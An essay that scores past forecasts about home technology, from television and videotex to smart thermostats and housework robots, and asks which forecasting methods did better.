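Nobody can check yet what growing up with an AI assistant does to people, but many forecasts about the home from past decades gave dates that have now passed.

A forecast about a household device can be partly right. Someone in 1980 might have predicted that most families would own a computer by 1990, plan their meals on it and eat better as a result. Most families did get one, but later and for other purposes, and hardly anyone would say it improved their diet. It therefore helps to score a forecast separately on whether households adopted the device, when they did so, what they used it for and what social effect it had.

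### Television and the informed voter

Sig Mickelson and Frank Stanton, executives at the CBS network, expected television to improve American democracy. Mickelson predicted in 1960 that it would give all Americans "a clearer understanding of trends and issues", and Stanton predicted in 1962 that it would create a direct link between Washington and the people (both quoted in Gentzkow).

Nearly nine in ten homes had a set by then, so both men had only the social effect left to forecast, and they had more than ten years of experience to go on. Turnout fell instead, even though voters had become richer and better educated and faced fewer legal barriers to registration, all of which should have raised it. In both the 1980s and the 1990s, average turnout in presidential elections was lower than in any decade since the 1920s and, outside the South, lower than in any decade since the 1820s. Television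 explains only part of the decline, and people can vote less while knowing more. But the 1952 election survey suggests that early viewers also knew less about their candidates for Congress.

Mickelson and Stanton seem to have assumed that television would carry a lot of political news because it could. When Stanton made his prediction, his own network's evening news lasted fifteen minutes. The prediction would have been more accurate in Norway, where voter turnout rose after state television arrived.

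### Home computing in 1984

Forecasters of home computing often gave numbers as well as dates, which makes their forecasts easier to score. Baer's 1984 review of the field, *Information Technologies in the Home*, used figures from 1983, when 11 percent of American households had a video recorder and 9 percent had a computer.

Industry forecasts for video recorders were too low. Baer reported projections that 30 percent of households would have one by 1986 and perhaps 50 percent by 1990, but at least 70 percent had one by 1990. People used the machines much as Baer described, to record programmes for later and to play rented films.

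The forecast for online services was far too high. *Videotex* was an early service that showed pages of news, prices and goods for sale on a home screen, usually over a telephone line. Under a 1980 forecast, 5 percent of American households would use it by 1985. Forester (1992), in *Megatrends or Megamistakes?*, reported that the share was still below 1 percent years after that date. The share of American households online passed 5 percent only between 1994 and 1998, through the internet.

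The 1980 forecast was wrong about videotex, which households never adopted. It was right that they would read the news and shop on a screen, though they began doing so more than ten years later than predicted.

Baer had a good explanation for why video recorders and network services fared so differently. A video recorder works by itself, so a manufacturer can design it, sell it and succeed within a few years. A network service depends on telephone or cable companies, regulators and compatible equipment in other places, so it may need a decade or more. But Baer did not apply this reasoning consistently, and thought home banking and similar services were close to taking off. At the time, the two banks with the best-known services had a little over 20,000 home customers between them.

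Buyers were not much better at predicting what they would do with a computer. In a 1983 survey, 53 percent of people interested in getting one expected to use it for household budgeting and 21 percent for games. Among people who had bought one, 27 percent mentioned budgeting and 41 percent games. The two groups were different people, so the gap does not prove that anyone's plans changed, but it is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how they would use a device they have never owned.

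Baer's best forecast was about working from home. Forecasters in the 1970s had expected a large shift away from offices, which clearly had not happened by 1984. Some had assumed that petrol prices would keep rising as they had in the energy crisis of 1973–74, until people could not afford to commute. Others had assumed that people would work entirely at home or entirely at the office. Baer expected most people to do some of each, and the change to be slow.

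When the *Los Angeles Times* installed a new computer system in 1982, the designers let distant reporters dial in but did not expect local reporters to want to do the same from home. By 1984, more than a hundred reporters were regularly writing on portable or home computers, though they still wanted their own desks at the office.

Baer also looked at obstacles that better computers would not remove. In 1983 the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, called for a ban on computer work at home because it feared employers would underpay isolated clerical workers. Chicago used a zoning law to stop a teacher and his wife from writing a textbook on their home computer.

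Baer summed up the likely effects of information technology on four activities at home:

| Activity | Effect by 1984 | Expected over the next decade | Possible long-term effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Modest | Modest | Significant |
| Chores | Modest | Significant | Modest |
| Learning | Modest | Unsure | Significant |
| Relaxing | Significant | Significant | Significant |

The entries for working and relaxing have held up well. The ten-year forecast for chores has not, partly because home shopping and banking took much longer than Baer expected. The entry for learning is harder to judge because trials of free home computers and AI tutors have had mixed results.

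### Forester's double lesson

Forester, who taught computing at Griffith University in Australia, listed many failed forecasts in a speech in Zurich in November 1991. The newspaper company Knight-Ridder signed up only 5,000 customers for Viewtron, its home shopping and information service, and lost $50 million before closing it in 1986. Chemical Bank closed its home banking service in 1988. About 10 percent of workers in the United States and Europe worked full-time from home, much as they always had, and few of them used a computer to avoid commuting.

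Forecasts about leisure were no more accurate. In 1967, one forecaster predicted a 22-hour working week by 1985. According to a survey that Forester cites, the average American working week, including commuting, instead grew from under 41 hours in 1973 to nearly 47 in 1989.

Forester scored these predictions fairly. But he also concluded that "home life remains basically the same", that home banking was a flop and that home shopping had failed miserably. The Elon/Pew Predictions Database lists the remark about home life as a 1992 prediction, which is a little unfair, because Forester was describing the present. The remark was a reasonable description of 1991 but a poor guide to the next thirty years.

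Nearly all American adults now use the internet, and shopping and banking online are ordinary. Many office workers began working from home when the pandemic closed their offices in 2020, and some still do for part of the week. Baer expected a similar mixture but did not foresee what would cause it.

Some of Forester's reasons for doubt applied only to the services of the time. Home shopping had complicated instructions, a poor choice of goods, and problems with payment and delivery, most of which companies later fixed. He also argued that home banking could not dispense cash and that most people did too little banking to justify the charges. Both objections mattered less once people paid for more things by card and already had an internet connection for other reasons.

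His other reasons have lasted better. He pointed out that many people enjoy going to the shops, that many jobs cannot be done at home, and that home workers can become lonely or find it hard to stop working. He had worked from home for seven years while bringing up a young family, and of five other home workers he followed in Britain, only one kept it up. These points explain quite well why people still go to offices and shops, but they do not show that people would refuse to work or shop at home on other days.

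Home life is still "basically the same" if that means families cook, clean and put children to bed. But many American adults are now online almost constantly, and it would be odd not to count that as a change. DiMaggio and Cohen made a similar mistake ten years after Forester, when they took a slowdown in internet use for a lasting limit.

Forester is therefore useful both as a critic of forecasts and as an example of how critics can go wrong. A forecast that gets the date wrong may still be right about the product. If the product failed to spread because nobody wants it, it will probably keep failing, but if it is still too expensive or awkward, people may adopt it later.

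### Webb's forecasts for 2010 and 2020

William Webb, who worked for a wireless company in Cambridge, made detailed predictions in 2000 about the home of 2010. He then did something few forecasters do and marked them himself, in a chapter of *The Connected Home* (Harper, 2011):

| Prediction for 2010 | Webb's verdict |
|---|---|
| Many homes have a wireless network, using Bluetooth | Right, but they use Wi-Fi |
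| Mobile phones work through the home network | Mostly wrong |
| Video makes up 1 to 2 percent of communication at home | Probably about right |
| Household machines communicate with one another | Too optimistic |
| People control machines by speech | Too optimistic |
| The phone gets the home to start the coffee, lights and heating | Wrong |
| The phone wakes its owner | Right |

He correctly predicted that homes would adopt wireless networks, and his mistake about which kind made little difference. However, he was wrong about what people would use them for. Engineers had already worked out how a mobile phone could switch its calls to a home network, but mobile companies had no reason to offer this and customers saw little benefit.

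Connecting the lights and heating was even harder. Every house was different, rewiring was expensive, and people preferred an occasional cold room to a complicated system that might break. Webb thinks he was wrong to ask what a smart home would look like, because the question assumed that homes would become smart, when people mostly wanted personal devices that worked just as well outside the home.

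At least once he underestimated how far technology would advance. In his imagined future, a man on his way to the airport remembers that he will miss a television programme. His phone cannot reach the home network from outside, so he leaves a message asking his wife to set the video recorder. By 2010 many people could have watched the programme online afterwards.

Harper's introduction to the same book describes similar surprises. Companies had expected viewers to interact with internet television instead of just watching it, but families often watched to be together. People had expected home networks to bring work into the home, but by 2011 they had done more to bring in friends. Search engines became one of the main household tools, although researchers studying smart homes ten years earlier had written very little about them. Harper also notes that the house of his former boss, Bill Gates,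 seemed to work like a smart home partly because it had full-time staff.

Webb's predictions for 2020 were more cautious and, by a rough judgement, more accurate. He expected people to keep music, photos and video online instead of on a server at home. Many do, although they often stream from a company's catalogue without owning what they play. He was right that more households would give up their home telephone and that connected lights and heating would spread slowly. Tablets became common, as he predicted, but people probably use their phones for most of the tasks he expected them to do on tablets left around the house. He was wrong that most homes would pay for an IT support contract.

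Webb was too cautious and, like Forester, dismissed ideas that were only late in arriving. He left speech control out of his main predictions for 2020 because he considered it a failure, but Amazon released the voice-controlled Echo in 2014. He also thought further advances in labour-saving machines were unlikely, partly because few people had bought robotic vacuum cleaners. By 2023 household robots, mainly vacuum cleaners and mops, were the most widely sold robots in the world, according to a study of automated housework by Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues.

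### What thermostats were supposed to save

A forecaster can correctly predict that people will install a device and how it will work, but still be wrong about its effect. The best test of this comes from smart thermostats, which let people schedule the temperature and change it remotely. The manufacturer Nest advertised savings of 10 to 12 percent on heating and 15 percent on cooling, and its competitor ecobee advertised up to 23 percent on both.

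These percentages apply only to heating and cooling, so the savings are a smaller share of a household's total energy use. Ecobee also compared its thermostat with one held at a constant temperature, so a family that already turned the heating down at night should expect to save less. Engineers' estimates for California were lower but still too high.

For *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022), the researchers recruited 1,385 Californian households that were willing to have a smart thermostat. They gave one to a randomly chosen group, while the others kept their old thermostats, and then followed everyone's energy use for 18 months:

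| Change in household use | Electricity | Natural gas |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering estimate | −1.3% | −4.0% |
| Field experiment | −0.09% | +1.7% |

Neither result of the experiment is statistically distinguishable from zero. The thermostats didn't save a noticeable amount of energy, but they probably didn't increase gas use either.

Brandon and colleagues could see why from the thermostats' records of how people used them. The schedules were sensible on average, but people overrode them about 1.7 times a day, usually with a setting that used more energy. Suppose a schedule saves a family 10 units of gas on each day they leave it alone. On other days, someone feels cold, turns up the heating and forgets about it, which uses 5 extra units. If that happens on two days out of three, the family saves 10 units and wastes 10 every three days, so the thermostat saves no gas overall.

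Households that kept to efficient settings did save about as much as the engineers had predicted. Brandon and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, since careful people might have used less energy with any thermostat. But it suggests that the engineers misjudged how people would use the thermostats rather than how the thermostats worked.

The experiment covers one model in one part of California. People might override a newer thermostat less often if it learns their preferences, but that would not necessarily save energy. If people override the schedule because they want a warmer house, a thermostat that learns this will schedule a higher temperature.

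In 2019, according to a government count that Brandon and colleagues cite, 170 American energy providers were subsidising smart thermostats, largely on the basis of engineering estimates. Companies now make similar claims about the hours that AI will save at home. Testing those claims requires trials in real homes, because a laboratory test can measure how fast a machine folds a towel but not whether people refold it.

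### Robots and housework

For more than half a century, people have expected housework robots to arrive within a few decades. In a review that Forester cites, Schnaars found that leading scientists and futurists of the 1960s expected robots to be doing the housework by about 1990. Rottinghaus recalls Ray Bradbury's 1950 short story "There Will Come Soft Rains", set on 4 August 2026, in which an automated house cooks breakfast, serves it and clears up.

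Baer predicted more narrowly that a robot might vacuum a room in the 1990s without bumping into the furniture, if sensors became much better and cheaper. The first popular robotic vacuum, the Roomba, went on sale in 2002 and regularly bumped into furniture. Baer was right that robots would vacuum homes and that sensors would limit them, but a few years early about the date.

The most careful recent forecast is *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023). Between September 2020 and June 2021, the researchers asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how much automation could reduce the time people spend on each of 17 household tasks. The researchers used the *Delphi method*, in which people answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. This lets people learn from one another without a confident speaker dominating.

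On average, the experts thought that machines could take over 39 percent of the time spent on a task within ten years. The average was 44 percent for housework and 28 percent for care. Their estimates were highest for grocery shopping and lowest for childcare (University of Oxford, 2023). At those rates, a household that spends 25 hours a week on housework and five on care could save about 12.4 of its 30 hours, while one that spends ten on housework and 20 on care could save about ten.

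These figures deserve some caution. Fewer than a quarter of the 285 experts the researchers contacted took part. Japanese men were notably more pessimistic than the others, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues suspect that this reflects their lives at home, since working-age men in Japan spend only 18 percent as much time on domestic work as women do. If so, experts' forecasts may depend partly on how much housework they do themselves.

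More importantly, housework might fall by much less than 39 percent even if the forecast is correct, because "automatable" only describes what a machine could do, and families may not buy the machine. Washing dishes has been largely automatable for decades, but only 41 percent of British households owned a dishwasher in 2011, and only 25 percent of Japanese households did in 2014. Small kitchens may have been one reason.

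The experts' ten years will be up in 2030 or 2031, so a little over half of the time has passed. Grocery shopping fits their forecast fairly well already, since an assistant can help reorder food by voice. Robots that handle objects have further to go. These were some of the ones on sale or in trials in late 2026:

- The company 1X sells a humanoid robot called NEO for $20,000. According to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a remote operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it.
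- Tuesday Labs, a New York start-up, is taking $200 deposits for a two-legged robot that should tidy rooms, fetch things and water plants. *Media Monitor* (2026) puts its projected price at $20,000 and its first American deliveries in 2028 or later, and says that it still needs a major redesign.
- A San Francisco company offers house cleaning by humanoid robot as a service, according to Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*

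NEO shows why use should be scored separately from adoption. Someone who predicted in 2016 that people could buy a humanoid robot for the home by 2026 was right. But if a person steers the robot remotely, the buyer has in effect hired a cleaner who works through an expensive machine and can see inside the house. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, similarly notes that NEO's hands can sense touch and control their grip, but that it needs to act reliably by itself before it can take over everyday chores.

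Robots are getting better at working in unfamiliar homes, a considerable advance because earlier robots could not do it. In September the company Figure AI had a robot tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes that it had not seen in training. It completed about 56 percent of the tasks, according to *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (苏, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on when robots will reach ordinary homes.

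A robot that succeeds at 56 percent of its tasks is not yet much help to a family. If success on one task doesn't affect the next, it would complete three in a row only about 18 percent of the time (0.56³). Failures also take up time. If folding the towels takes a person ten minutes, and a failed attempt leaves five minutes of tidying up before the person folds them anyway, the robot saves an average of 3.4 minutes (0.56 × 10 − 0.44 × 5), and even that saving disappears if someone has to watch it for four minutes.

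At 95 percent the same calculation gives 9.25 minutes, so the benefit grows much faster than the success rate. Families may therefore see little point in a robot for several years and then change their minds suddenly. Dismissing housework robots as a fantasy because NEO uses an operator could repeat the mistake Forester made in generalizing from Viewtron.

Most current demand for humanoid robots comes from outside the home. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 of them in the first nine months of 2026, and that theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. Several Chinese companies are starting with hotels and care homes, where robots can practise the same few tasks many times a day. One of these companies, Zeno, has pairs of robots that make a bed together, and each robot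 waits if the other loses its grip on the quilt.

People in China's robot industry expect robots that can fetch things, do simple tidying and monitor the house to reach ordinary homes in three to five years, about when the Delphi experts' ten-year forecast period ends. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* also reports that experts expect wider adoption to take years. These forecasts are more modest than those of the 1960s and name particular tasks, which is encouraging, but some of the forecasters also sell robots.

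### Which methods did better

According to Forester, Brody reviewed market researchers' forecasts for products such as videotex and robots and found that the researchers had nearly always exaggerated sales, sometimes by a factor of hundreds, mainly because they got their information from inventors and sellers. They also forgot that people would keep using an old product if the new one was only slightly better.

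Extending a trend without asking what drives it also tends to fail. Schnaars found that even the best of the 1960s forecasts he reviewed got only about 15 percent right, and that a common mistake was to assume technology would keep advancing and spreading at the same rate. People who expected petrol prices to keep workers out of offices made this mistake. So did the futurist Patrick Dixon, who predicted in 1998 that homes would have a large number of telephone lines by 2005 because lines were getting cheaper. Broadband and mobile phones soon gave people less reason to want extra lines, even at lower prices.

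The forecasters who did better knew their subject in detail and usually predicted something less dramatic. Baer began with how people spent their time at home, then asked which technology might fit in. He pointed out that any new entertainment would have to take its hours mainly from television, because no other leisure activity took up much time. Webb checked his old predictions, worked out why they had failed and made better ones. Structured analogies also seem to help somewhat. But two forecasters are too few to show that any of these habits works reliably.

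Webb noticed that the safest prediction over the previous twenty years would have been that little would change at home, but its safety is a poor reason to make it. Suppose companies propose 100 new household products and five end up in most homes. A forecaster who says all 100 will fail is right 95 percent of the time. Another who picks 15 likely successes and catches four of the five is right only 88 percent of the time. Her list is still far more useful to anyone preparing for new products, because the first forecaster missed all five successes.

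Scores like these also require a complete list of what someone predicted, and people rarely have one. A futurist who gets ten of 200 predictions right can seem reliable by putting only those ten on a book cover, and a journalist can make the same person seem foolish by quoting ten of the worst. People mostly remember the astonishing successes and the funny failures, so remembered predictions are poor evidence of how often forecasters are right. Vague predictions make accuracy even harder to judge, because almost anything that happens later can seem to confirm them.

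The forecasts that survive in print are also a biased sample. Baer's and Webb's are easy to find because they appeared in books, while companies commissioned many others privately and had no reason to publish the bad ones. Lehdonvirta and colleagues avoided this problem by publishing every expert's individual predictions along with the averages, so anyone will be able to score all of them in 2031.
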